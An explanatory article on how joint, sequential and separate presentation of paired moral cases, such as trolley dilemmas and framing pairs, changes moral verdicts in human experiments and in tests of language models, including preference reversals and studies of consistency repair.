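# Joint and separate presentation of paired moral cases to people and language models

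## What are joint and separate presentation of moral cases?

Joint presentation and separate presentation are two ways of presenting a pair of moral cases to a judge. In joint presentation, the judge sees both cases before giving a verdict on either. In separate presentation, whoever judges one case does so without seeing the other. Psychologists and experimental philosophers use the two formats to study how people reach moral verdicts. Psychologists usually call them joint and separate evaluation. More recently, researchers have presented paired cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The verdicts often depend on the format, which makes it harder to tell what a judge thinks about either case.

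### The trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot published the original examples of the best-known paired cases in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, also a philosopher, reworked them in 1985. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing somebody into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet many people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push.

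In Push, unlike in Switch, the bystander both touches the victim and uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. Experimenters therefore added Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever and the victim falls through a trapdoor onto the track. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which the man's body catches in the wheels of a runaway boxcar and slows it enough for five workmen to escape.

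The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, would justify treating Switch differently from Push and Drop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. A traditional formulation requires that the act be good or indifferent in itself, that the agent intend the good effect and not the bad one, that the bad effect not produce the good one, and that there be a grave enough reason for allowing the bad effect. In Switch, the death on the side track does not help save the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. In Push and Drop, the plan fails without the victim. The doctrine does not take physical contact into account, so it treats Push and Drop alike.

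Philosophers dispute whether the doctrine explains the trolley verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one camp, which includes John Mikhail, that takes the paired intuitions as proof that people implicitly use a principle of this kind in moral judgment. Alison McIntyre denies that the doctrine can explain why diverting the trolley is permissible, and Thomson herself argued in 2008 that the bystander should leave the switch alone.

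Barak-Corren and colleagues also set out two principles on which Switch and Drop deserve the same verdict. Act utilitarianism, which ranks actions by their net benefit, favours acting in both cases. The action principle, as they call it, bans any harmful action whatever its consequences, so it favours acting in neither. Two people can therefore each give matching verdicts on Switch and Drop and still disagree with each other about whether to act.

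### Equivalent pairs and contrast pairs

Some paired cases, called equivalent pairs, differ only in a respect that the experimenter considers morally irrelevant, so the verdicts on them should match. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that anyone who judges an action wrong in one case is committed to the same verdict in every case with no morally relevant difference, such as the same story told in a Scottish accent.

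A less fanciful equivalent pair comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, used a version in which a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. A second wording describes the same two programmes by how many people will die. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Somebody who switches programmes in this way has made a mistake, and an observer can tell this without knowing which programme is right.

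Switch and Drop are a contrast pair, meaning that the difference between them may matter morally, so a judge can have a principled reason for giving different verdicts. Different verdicts are inconsistent only if the judge rejects the doctrine of double effect and every other principle that would separate the cases. Many judges have neither accepted nor rejected the doctrine. Barak-Corren and colleagues recount that when Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people in 2006 to justify their diverging trolley verdicts, a large majority could not, and only a small minority clearly appealed to the difference between intended and incidental harm. The different verdicts alone do not show whether such people are following a principle they cannot state, as Mikhail thinks they may be, or have two reactions and no principle, as a sceptic would say.

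Whether a pair counts as equivalent also depends on whose principles one applies. Push and Drop are equivalent under the doctrine of double effect, but they are a contrast pair for someone who thinks it is worse to harm a person face to face. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked their participants directly about the latter view.

The same difficulty arises in tests of language models. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) built sets of scenarios that they describe as morally equivalent. They gave three versions of each scenario to three fairly small open-weight models, always within one ethical theory (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). They then turned the answers into logical statements and counted the contradictions between them. The contradiction rate reached 78% for some scenarios. But the versions also varied "to reflect slightly different moral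 tensions", and different tensions may call for different answers. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from versions that are actually contrast pairs.

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency. They hold that a departure from each can sometimes be justified, and they criticise benchmarks that treat consistency as always good. Their criticism applies most clearly to contrast pairs, but it is much harder to think of a good reason for changing one's mind about the 800 patients because of the wording.

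### The formats, for people and for models

Experimenters present paired cases in four main ways. The simplest is separate presentation. For example, Barak-Corren and colleagues randomly assigned 300 online participants to three groups. One group read only a diverting case, and another read only a dropping case. Each person answered one question, "What would you do?"

In sequential presentation, the same person judges the cases one after the other. The academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment saw Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Randomising the order lets the experimenter test for an order effect, which is a difference in ratings of Switch between people who saw it first and people who saw it second.

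Joint presentation takes two forms. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise inconsistent verdicts, some participants saw both cases of an equivalent pair on one screen and rated each on a six-point scale. The study compares them with a "repeated separate evaluation" group, who saw the cases in sequence on separate screens. Despite its name, this is sequential presentation, because participants had already read the earlier case when they judged the later one.

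The other form of joint presentation makes people choose between the cases. Barak-Corren and colleagues' remaining group read about a single scene with two sets of tracks. The left switch would drop one man to save five, the right switch would divert a boxcar onto one man to save three, and there was time to use at most one switch. Because the number saved on the right was lowered from five to three, each option matched a different principle. Dropping the man matched utilitarianism, diverting the boxcar matched double effect, and doing nothing matched the action principle.

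Participants who rate two cases can call both actions permissible, but a forced choice makes them rank the actions. A participant who has time to throw only one switch may choose to drop the man while thinking that diverting the boxcar would also have been acceptable. The choice shows which consideration prevails when the two conflict, but it does not give the experimenter two verdicts to check for a match. It can reveal a preference reversal, in which one option does better under separate presentation and the other does better under joint presentation.

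Testers can query a language model in ways that correspond to each format. A model's context is the text available to it while it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The model produces its answer one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution in a process called sampling, so the same question can get different answers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, some variation remains even when the tester sets the model to always take the most probable piece.

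Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) name three modes of presentation in *QSTN*, a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models. In single-item mode, each question goes into a new query that contains nothing from earlier ones. In sequential mode, the questions follow one another in the same conversation. In battery mode, a single prompt holds all the questions, and the model answers them in one reply.

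| Format | With people | With a language model | Term in Kreutner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Different people judge each case | Each case in a fresh context | Single-item |
| Sequential | One person judges the cases in turn | Several turns of one conversation | Sequential |
| Joint, two ratings | Both cases on one screen, a rating for each | One prompt with both cases, one reply with both verdicts | Battery |
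| Joint, forced choice | Both cases in one scene, one choice | One prompt that asks for a choice between the cases | None |

The columns match only roughly in places. A person looking at two cases on one screen can often rate the lower one first, or go back and change the upper rating. In battery mode, a model has both cases in context from the start, but it writes its reply in order, so its first verdict is also in context when it writes the second. A model that reasons at length before replying might decide both verdicts before giving either.

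According to Anthropic, newer Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, while the service removes it for many older ones. In sequential mode, a newer model therefore gives its second verdict with both the first verdict and the reasoning behind it in context, while many older models have only the visible reply.

The choice of mode affects the answers. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer 16 questions in the role of 7,530 American survey respondents, rating their feelings toward social groups from 0 to 100, and collected about 10.8 million answers. With their reference model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, battery mode brought the spread of answers within subpopulations about 8% closer to the real spread than single-item mode did, but accuracy for individual respondents hardly changed. We can learn little about moral cases from these results, because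 the models were answering survey questions. The savings in calls and computing time do carry over. Battery mode needed one call where single-item mode needed sixteen, and took less than half the computing time. Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for questionnaires with long persona descriptions, subject to checks. A tester who followed that advice with paired moral cases would be using joint presentation, perhaps unintentionally, and would have no separate verdicts for comparison.

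### Different people and fresh contexts

The row for separate presentation is the loosest match in the table. In studies of people, separate presentation normally means showing each case to a different group. If most of one group would divert the trolley and most of the other would refuse to drop the man, the experimenter learns that similar groups respond differently to the two cases. No one has contradicted themselves, because each person judged only one case.

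Demaree-Cotton uses differences between groups to estimate how likely an individual's judgment is to change with the wording. If 90% of people call an action right under one wording and 20% under another, she infers a 70% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have judged otherwise under the other wording. This assumes that nobody's judgment changes against the general trend. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and with other percentages the range can be far wider. For example, if exactly half of each group approves, the wording might affect no one or reverse every verdict.

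Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of moral framing effects, and they tested the same people under both framings instead. Group results need not mislead, however. *Moral preference reversals* reports that judgments of sacrificial dilemmas reversed between separate and joint evaluation, both when different people judged under each format and when the same people did. But when the same people are tested twice, they may remember their first verdict and let it influence the second, which is the same problem that sequential presentation has.

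A tester can avoid this trade-off with a language model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service through which programmers query Claude as stateless, meaning that the programmer ordinarily sends the whole conversation with every request. A request that contains only Drop therefore gives the model no trace of an earlier request about Switch, so the same model can judge both cases without either verdict influencing the other. The tester can ask the same model about both wordings, whereas Demaree-Cotton has to estimate from group percentages what the same judge would have said under the other wording.

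The tester has to make sure that the context is fresh. Opening a new chat is not always enough, because chat products may insert notes from earlier conversations before the user's first message, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes. Because sampling is random, a single mismatch between answers from two fresh contexts may also be due to chance, and only repeated runs can show whether the model tends to answer Switch and Drop differently.

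A fresh context also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, which may well include a lot of writing about trolley cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman expected that philosophers who saw one trolley case could guess what sort of case would come next. Similarly, a model that receives only Switch may already be familiar with Push.

A judge, human or artificial, may give different verdicts on two cases presented separately but matching verdicts when the cases are presented together. The comparison may have brought out a principle the judge already held, or the judge may have fitted one answer to the other to look consistent. With a contrast pair, the matching verdicts might even be the mistaken ones. The separate verdicts may also have been stable, since, as the Experimental Philosophy Blog points out, a person's intuitions can each be stable and still contradict one another without the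 person noticing. The tester therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge applied a principle or only tried to look consistent.

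## Do moral verdicts change when people see both cases together?

Moral verdicts often change when people see both cases together. Decision researchers first found preference reversals in judgments of things like salaries and consumer goods, and much of the later work on moral cases builds on their explanation.

### Why comparison changes what counts

Barak-Corren and colleagues illustrate the effect with two job offers from a 1994 study. One pays you $75,000 a year, the same as other candidates with similar credentials. The other pays you $85,000 but pays those candidates $95,000. People tend to rate the equal offer more highly when they consider the offers one at a time, but tend to prefer the one that pays them more when they see both.

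*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposed an explanation, and *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) applied it to a wide range of earlier findings. According to the hypothesis, some attributes of an option are hard to evaluate alone, meaning that even a judge who understands the attribute can't tell how good a given value is without something to compare it with. For example, a traveller who doesn't know the local prices can't tell whether $50 is a good rate for a hotel room.

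Someone who sees only the $85,000 offer has just a rough idea of how good the pay is, because they have no other salary to compare it with. They form much the same impression of the pay as someone who sees only the $75,000 offer. But they can see, and resent, that the company would pay comparable people $10,000 more without needing a second offer for comparison. Fairness therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two ratings. A reader who sees both offers knows exactly how much income they would give up by taking the equal one. Pay then counts for more in their judgment, while fairness counts for little more than before because it was already easy to judge. If they care enough about the money, their preference reverses in favor of the $85,000 offer.

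On this account, the comparison lets people act on a concern about money they already had, and need not make them care about it more. The example fits imperfectly because the original participants were business students, who presumably knew something about salaries. Hsee and colleagues concede this and suggest that salary was already familiar to the students, but seeing both figures made it even easier to judge.

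In a test of the first step of the argument, 294 students rated a fictitious applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score for the applicant on an invented exam, either 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. The score influenced ratings much more when students knew the range of scores. Students who knew nothing about the range gave applicants with the lowest score an average rating of 5.13 and those with the highest 5.84. Among students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

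An experiment with two CD players tested the explanation for the reversals. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. The 202 participants learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but few people know whether 0.01% is good or bad. Those who saw only one player offered an average of $256 for the 20-disc model and $212 for the better-sounding one. Those who saw both offered $204 for the 20-disc model and $228 for the better-sounding one. Other participants also learned that most players had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%, and they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player or both. The range gave them information that the others could get only by comparing the players.

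Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed a rival explanation in 1998 for cases that set money against fairness. They suggested that people judging one option follow what they want, while people comparing options follow what they think they should do. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for those cases but object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute is the "want" and which is the "should". The want/should explanation also does not explain why information about the range of distortion ratings removed a reversal.

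The evaluability hypothesis seems to fit moral cases, though less closely than it fits CD players. A reader can recoil from a brutal killing without seeing another case, but may not know whether saving five lives is a lot or a little for a dilemma of this kind. However, a trolley case already contains a comparison between the one who dies and the five who live, and Barak-Corren and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone overlooks it. A second case adds a comparison between saving five lives and saving three, or between saving five and saving a hundred.

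### Moral rules and total harm

*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) used seven problems in which public officials must either cause a harm or allow a greater one. In one, an epidemic will kill 600 children unless they receive a vaccine that will kill 480 of them. One official, Julie, does not want to kill any child, so she withholds the vaccine and all 600 die. Another, Rich, calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 and administers it. The other problems concerned poor people, jobs, dolphins, fish, birds and trees. In all seven, acting destroyed 80% of what was at stake and doing nothing lost all of it.

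Bartels also recorded which participants held a "protected value" in each area, meaning a rule against causing the harm however great the benefits. Participants then rated their approval of each official's decision from 1 to 8. When they read one decision at a time, their approval of the harmful action averaged 5.39 in areas where they held no protected value and 4.30 in areas where they did. Their approval of doing nothing was about the same either way, at 4.17 and 4.07.

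About two months later, 32 of the 48 participants came back and read both officials' decisions before rating either. They now clearly preferred the harmful action, whether or not they held a protected value. The change was largest in the vaccine problem. Participants with a protected value about children gave Rich an average of 2.2 and Julie 3.6 when they judged the decisions one at a time. When they saw both together, Rich's average rose to 5.2 and Julie's stayed at 3.6. The full group had already preferred action in the first session, so joint presentation mostly strengthened that preference. It reversed the order mainly for people whose rule had counted strongly against the action.

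Bartels concludes that the total harm influenced approval in joint presentation, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. The design does not support the second claim. The official who acted always caused the smaller loss, so the experiment never varied the distinction while holding the total harm fixed. A participant who thought killing somewhat worse than letting die, but cared more about the 120 children Rich saved, would have given the same ratings. The results show that the distinction was outweighed, but it may still have had some influence.

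The comparison between formats also has weaknesses. All participants judged the decisions one at a time first, and a third did not return for the second session. Those who dropped out had not differed measurably from those who returned. The first session used sequential presentation, because each participant rated both Julie and Rich on separate trials. Some participants probably remembered one official when they judged the other, which would have made the two sessions more alike and made the effect of joint presentation look smaller.

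Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty work, clean hands*, found a similar pattern for harm done through other people. Whether an agent caused the harm directly or through somebody else affected people's judgments when they saw the cases separately, but not when they saw them together.

### Choosing between two switches

Participants in these policy experiments could approve or disapprove of both decisions. In the first trolley experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues, participants who saw both emergencies could act in only one, either by dropping a man to save five people or by diverting a boxcar onto one man to save three.

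When people saw the cases separately, 75.5% said they would divert the boxcar and 41% said they would drop the man, even though dropping him saved more people. When they saw both cases together, 45% chose to drop the man, 37.2% chose to do neither, and only 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar.

The doctrine of double effect favours diverting, so support for diverting should have held steady if the comparison had brought the doctrine to mind. Nor did people settle on diverting as a compromise, although it was the middle option in the number of lives saved and people often choose middle options. Barak-Corren and colleagues infer that a direct conflict leads people to look for a principle they can easily state. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, unlike the difference between intended and incidental harm.

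They inferred these principles from participants' choices, but the same choice can have several causes. A participant may do nothing because they think harming people is wrong, or because they want to avoid an unpleasant decision. To investigate this, the researchers told participants in the joint condition of the second experiment to assume that their first choice was no longer available. One sample said what they would do and another what they should do, because people might think it right to drop the man but doubt that they could bring themselves to do it.

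In both samples, the first choices followed much the same pattern as before. Of the 30 people who at first said they would do neither, 19 switched to dropping the man and 9 to diverting the boxcar. Of the 32 who at first said they should do neither, 18 switched to dropping and 11 to diverting. The others repeated their first choice or gave no second one. When these second choices are added to everyone else's first choices, about 65% of each sample favoured dropping and roughly a third favoured diverting.

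The second choices come from small groups, and an 18 to 11 split could easily be due to chance. These choices also do not show that people gave up a rule against harm lightly. Such a rule forbids both actions without ranking them, so someone who sincerely holds it needs another reason to choose between them, and the number of lives is an obvious one. Berman and Kupor (2020) make the related point that people who refuse a trade-off when they can avoid doing any harm may find it attractive once they have to do some.

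In a third experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues asked 330 people how moral the actions would be. Those who saw one case rated diverting at 6.04 out of 10 and dropping at 5.00. Those who saw both compared the morality of the two actions on a scale from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better), and the average was −0.45. This preference reversal was weak, as the 95% confidence interval (−0.87 to −0.02) barely excluded zero. It occurred even though dropping the man saved two more people.

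In all three experiments, people who saw both cases chose between the actions or ranked them, and the actions saved different numbers of lives. The answers therefore show which consideration mattered more to people, but not whether each person's verdicts on the two cases matched after seeing them together.

The three-way choice changed the number of options as well as the format, and extra options can themselves affect moral choices. Hao and Lewis (2024) study attraction effects in ethical decisions, where adding a third option changes people's preference between the other two. They attribute part of the variation between people to differences in how people rank the relevant attributes. Barak-Corren and colleagues tried to limit one such influence by making the number of deaths in the diverting case exactly halfway between the others, so that it resembled neither more closely, but a third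 option could still have other effects.

### Direct and indirect killing

Researchers can avoid a forced choice by having people rate each case. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues on work they published in 2024, describes studies that used six pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each dilemma, somebody kills one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves 5 others. In the other, somebody kills one person directly, with what the poster calls "heinous violence", and saves 100. In the first study, 305 online participants rated how right or wrong the killings were. One group saw only the direct killings, another only the indirect ones, and a third saw both versions of each dilemma on the same page.

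| Mean rating (higher = more right) | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate presentation | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Joint presentation | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Landy and colleagues call this a significant reversal, a phrase that is easy to misread. They used Hsee's test for comparing formats, which takes the difference between the two joint means, subtracts the difference between the two separate means, and checks whether the result could plausibly be zero. Here the result is (0.59 − 0.50) − (0.13 − 1.32) = 1.28, with a p-value of 0.010. That is good evidence that the gap between the two killings changed with the format, but not that people who saw both cases thought the direct killing better. The joint means differ by only 0.09, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3, so it would be safer to say that joint presentation closed the gap.

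Most of the change came from the indirect killing, whose rating fell by 0.82, while the rating of the direct killing rose by 0.46. If the comparison made people more impressed by the hundred lives, that would explain the rise but would not by itself explain such a large fall. Perhaps saving five people seemed less worthwhile next to saving a hundred, or the brutal direct killing reminded people that the indirect one was a killing too. The mean ratings fit either explanation.

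The published paper, *Moral preference reversals*, also reports the effect in people who judged under both formats, so the effect does not depend on comparing different groups of people. The paper covers six studies, five of them preregistered, with 719 participants in total.

Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments "on the fly". On this view, a participant who rates the direct killing forms an opinion from whatever the task makes salient, rather than recalling one they already hold, so a different task can produce a different opinion. Psychologists have long said the same about consumer preferences.

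The evaluability hypothesis could explain the joint and separate results without assuming that people make up their judgments as they go. People might care consistently about the number of lives saved but be unable to express this when they see only one number. They may also rate each case against others of its kind. In an experiment described by Hsee and colleagues, students thought that a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because $45 is expensive for a scarf and $55 is cheap for a coat. The students' views about money could still have been stable. Neither Barak-Corren's group nor Landy's ran a moral version of the CD-player experiment, in which people who see one dilemma would also learn how many lives such dilemmas usually involve. If that information removed the reversal, there would be less reason to think that people make up their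 judgments as they go.

Three of the other studies on the poster support the constructed view better, because participants considered both killings in every task and only the question changed. Some participants chose which killing was more right. On average, they picked the direct killing that saved 100 people in 60% of the pairs. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number of lives saved to make the two killings equally right. Someone who answers that the direct killing would have to save 30 people implies that it is the better action if it saves 100. By this measure, participants favoured the direct killing in 92% of the pairs. Landy and colleagues tested 134 undergraduates in the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. The same students favoured the direct killing in 86% of the pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating.

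A lack of information explains this difference less easily, because participants who chose between the killings could also compare the numbers of lives. But in the matching task, participants had to give a number even if they thought no number would be enough, and any figure below 100 counted as favouring the direct killing. Some of the 92% may therefore reflect people complying with an odd request.

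Studies of medical decisions that involve no killing have found a similar effect. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked members of the public about programmes for cancer patients, some of which gave better odds of survival while others spared patients more suffering. Participants gave survival more weight when they saw the programmes in pairs than when they saw them one after another. Lemli and Landy point out that sequential presentation should make the effect harder to find, because people can compare each programme with earlier ones they remember.

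In experiments by Erlandsson, participants rated programmes that helped different groups of people. Those who saw one programme at a time gave similar ratings however many people it helped. When the programmes appeared together, the number of lives saved had a large influence on the ratings.

### A divided group

In these experiments, people usually gave more weight to numbers when they could compare them, and less weight to how somebody caused a harm. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that joint presentation may still divide a group into people who think that harm for the greater good is always justified and people who think that it never is, rather than bring the group closer to a single, broadly utilitarian view. The principles that are easiest to state give the same answer to both cases, so people who look for such a principle end up at one extreme or the other.

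A simple calculation helps show how much of this happened in their data. Suppose that everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and that anyone willing to do both would save the larger number if forced to choose. Then the separate answers imply how a group would choose in the joint condition if nobody's view of either action changed. In the first experiment, 41% would drop the man, 34% would divert the boxcar but not drop the man (75.5% minus 41%), and 25% would do neither.

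| | Drop | Divert | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment 1: expected if no views changed | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Experiment 1: actual joint choices | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Experiment 2, "would": expected | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, "would": actual | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Experiment 2, "should": expected | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Experiment 2, "should": actual | 46% | 19% | 36% |

The actual share who dropped the man was close to the expected share in the first two samples and somewhat higher in the third. So most of the fall in support for diverting, from 75.5% to 18.1%, may involve no change of moral view. Many people who would divert a boxcar if that were the only way to help would rather save five than three when they can. That preference doesn't explain why fewer people than expected chose the middle position of diverting but not dropping, and more did nothing. The pattern roughly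 fits a group dividing between dropping the man and doing nothing, though inaction accounts for most of the growth in the first two samples. In the third, dropping and inaction grew by similar amounts. Some of the extra inaction may also come from people avoiding a hard choice. The expected figures rest on small groups and an untested assumption about individuals, so differences of a few points mean little.

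The matching studies offer a way to check whether people fall into two firm camps. Participants chose between a direct and an indirect killing in six pairs, always with 100 lives against 5. Somebody who always went by the number of lives would have chosen the direct killing in every pair, and somebody who always objected to the more brutal method would never have chosen it. On average, participants chose the direct killing in 60% of the pairs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, which implies that at least about two-thirds of them chose the direct killing in some pairs and the indirect killing in others. The killings differed from pair to pair, so these people were not necessarily inconsistent, but they were not following either rule without exception. Even with both cases in view, most of them seem to have weighed the numbers against the details of each killing.

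## Does seeing both cases make people more consistent, and is the joint verdict better?

In a large experiment from 2026, people gave more consistent verdicts after seeing both cases of an equivalent pair on one screen. They also became more consistent, though less so, when they judged the cases a second time on separate screens. It is harder to say whether their new verdicts were better, because two verdicts can match and both be wrong.

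### Judging the same pairs twice

The experiment is Study 2 of *Fallible but improvable*. The programme of ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, credits the work to Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi. After a pilot with 148 people and an exploratory study with 451, the researchers recruited 1,313 people online. Each participant rated both cases in five equivalent pairs and then rated all the cases again.

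In the second round, one group saw the cases on separate screens again, and another saw each pair on one screen. A third group first reviewed their first-round ratings and said whether those ratings were consistent with each other, then saw each pair on one screen.

The researchers measured inconsistency as the gap between a person's two ratings in each pair. On the six-point scale, someone who rated one case 2 and its partner 5 had a gap of 3. Adding the gaps from all five pairs gives an inconsistency score between 0 and 25.

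In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. Most of these differences must have been small, since the average score was 5.16, a gap of about one point per pair. Someone who rated one case 4 and the other 5 counted as inconsistent, although few people would call that a contradiction.

| | Separate screens again | One screen | One screen after the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
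| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per person | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs: fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap smaller but not gone | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap larger | 7% | 7% | 5% |

People who saw the cases together reduced their scores by 15 percentage points more than people who saw them on separate screens. The difference is statistically clear but modest (Cohen's d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). The prompt seemed to reduce scores by another 10 points, but that difference was not significant (p = .069), and the prompt group did not fully resolve more of its inconsistencies than the other joint group.

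The percentages in the third row average each person's own reduction. The group averages in the first two rows imply falls of 28%, 42% and 46%, which make the prompt's advantage look even smaller. By these figures, even without joint presentation, the group that saw separate screens twice improved about two-thirds as much as the one-screen group.

Nearly half of the initial inconsistencies in the one-screen group remained at least partly, even though participants could see both cases. Some of these people may have thought that the cases really differed. That explanation works less well for those who acknowledged being inconsistent. They were more likely than others to reduce the inconsistency, but many left it in place. Perhaps they couldn't decide which rating to change, or didn't think a one-point gap was worth fixing. Other people reduced an inconsistency they had not acknowledged.

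### How much do verdicts change anyway?

People also change their verdicts when the presentation stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant saw them in the same order both times. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make earlier answers harder to remember.

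Participants changed their rating of a dilemma between the two sessions 49% of the time, by almost two points on average. In 14% of cases they switched sides of the seven-point scale, for example from thinking the agent should push a man off a footbridge to thinking the agent should not. Only 5% of participants repeated their first rating on all six dilemmas.

These figures imply an average change of about 0.95 points when people judge the same case twice. In the 2026 experiment, the average first-round gap between two equivalent cases was 1.03 points. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different cases and scales, and people's judgments should fluctuate less within one session than over a week. Still, much of the first-round inconsistency may have been ordinary fluctuation rather than a response to differences between the cases.

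Fluctuation in people's ratings can also look like self-correction. Someone who happens to rate two cases differently on one occasion may well rate them the same on the next, and this probably explains some of the 38% of inconsistencies that people resolved on separate screens. The overall score is a better guide because it includes pairs that started out consistent and could drift apart. Fluctuation of the same size in both rounds would have left the average score about the same, but it fell from 5.11 to 3.68, so repetition did bring people's ratings closer together.

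People may become more consistent with practice, without noticing that they were ever inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought most of their participants back for a third session, and answers changed by an average of about 0.76 points between the second and third sessions, a fifth less than between the first and second. This is weak evidence, because the people who returned may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

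### Why do people bring their verdicts together?

Practice does not explain why people improved more when they saw both cases on one screen. The researchers connect their results to moral consistency reasoning, a process that the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described in 2012. According to Campbell and Kumar, people want to treat like cases alike and feel uncomfortable when they find that they have not.

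Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, sets out the steps with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people quickly judge that they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit. Many of them judge just as quickly that they may spend money on luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad. On reflection, a person may notice that the cases look alike and consider whether a difference such as distance matters morally. If it does not seem to, the person feels the conflict and wants to end it. They can revise the verdict they find harder to defend, or they can look for another difference, such as the many other people who could help the starving child. Singer tests this difference by adding idle bystanders to the pond case, and the process starts again.

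This account predicts that people will narrow the gap by revising the less defensible verdict, but will leave both verdicts unchanged if they see a relevant difference between the cases. The inconsistency score can't show which verdict people revised, because it measures only the size of the gap.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt that anyone has shown how much moral consistency reasoning changes people's minds. They found only three papers that Campbell and Kumar cite as evidence that it does. All three concern the order in which people read trolley cases, the effects are small, and other explanations are available. The 2026 experiment is more relevant because it let people revise their own verdicts and recorded what they did. It does not answer Rehren and Blunden's other objection that nobody knows whether such revisions last, because participants made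 both sets of ratings within one short online experiment.

The advantage of showing cases on one screen may come from making inconsistencies easier to notice. A participant who rates ten cases on ten screens may not remember their answer to the third when they reach the eighth. This explanation is compatible with Campbell and Kumar's account, because someone who notices an inconsistency still needs a reason to correct it.

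In two experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people, participants recognised inconsistency more often in other people's moral judgments than in their own (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). They also spent longer on other people's judgments, but this explained only a fraction of the difference. Making participants more accountable for their answers had no effect, which counts against the idea that they used motivated reasoning to protect themselves.

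If people were inconsistent mainly because they didn't notice it, the prompt might have helped more, since it included their earlier ratings and a direct question about consistency. Perhaps it added little because people could already see both cases on one screen. A group that received the prompt and then rated the cases on separate screens would have helped to settle this, but Study 2 didn't include one.

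Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and acted accordingly, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Anyone asked to rate the same ten cases again, this time in matching pairs, could reasonably suspect that the researchers were checking whether the answers matched. If demand were the main cause, the group that saw the prompt should have resolved the most inconsistencies, because the prompt made the purpose plain. That group resolved about as many as the group that saw the cases together without the prompt, so demand probably was not the main cause. However, the layout of the screen may already have revealed the purpose without the prompt.

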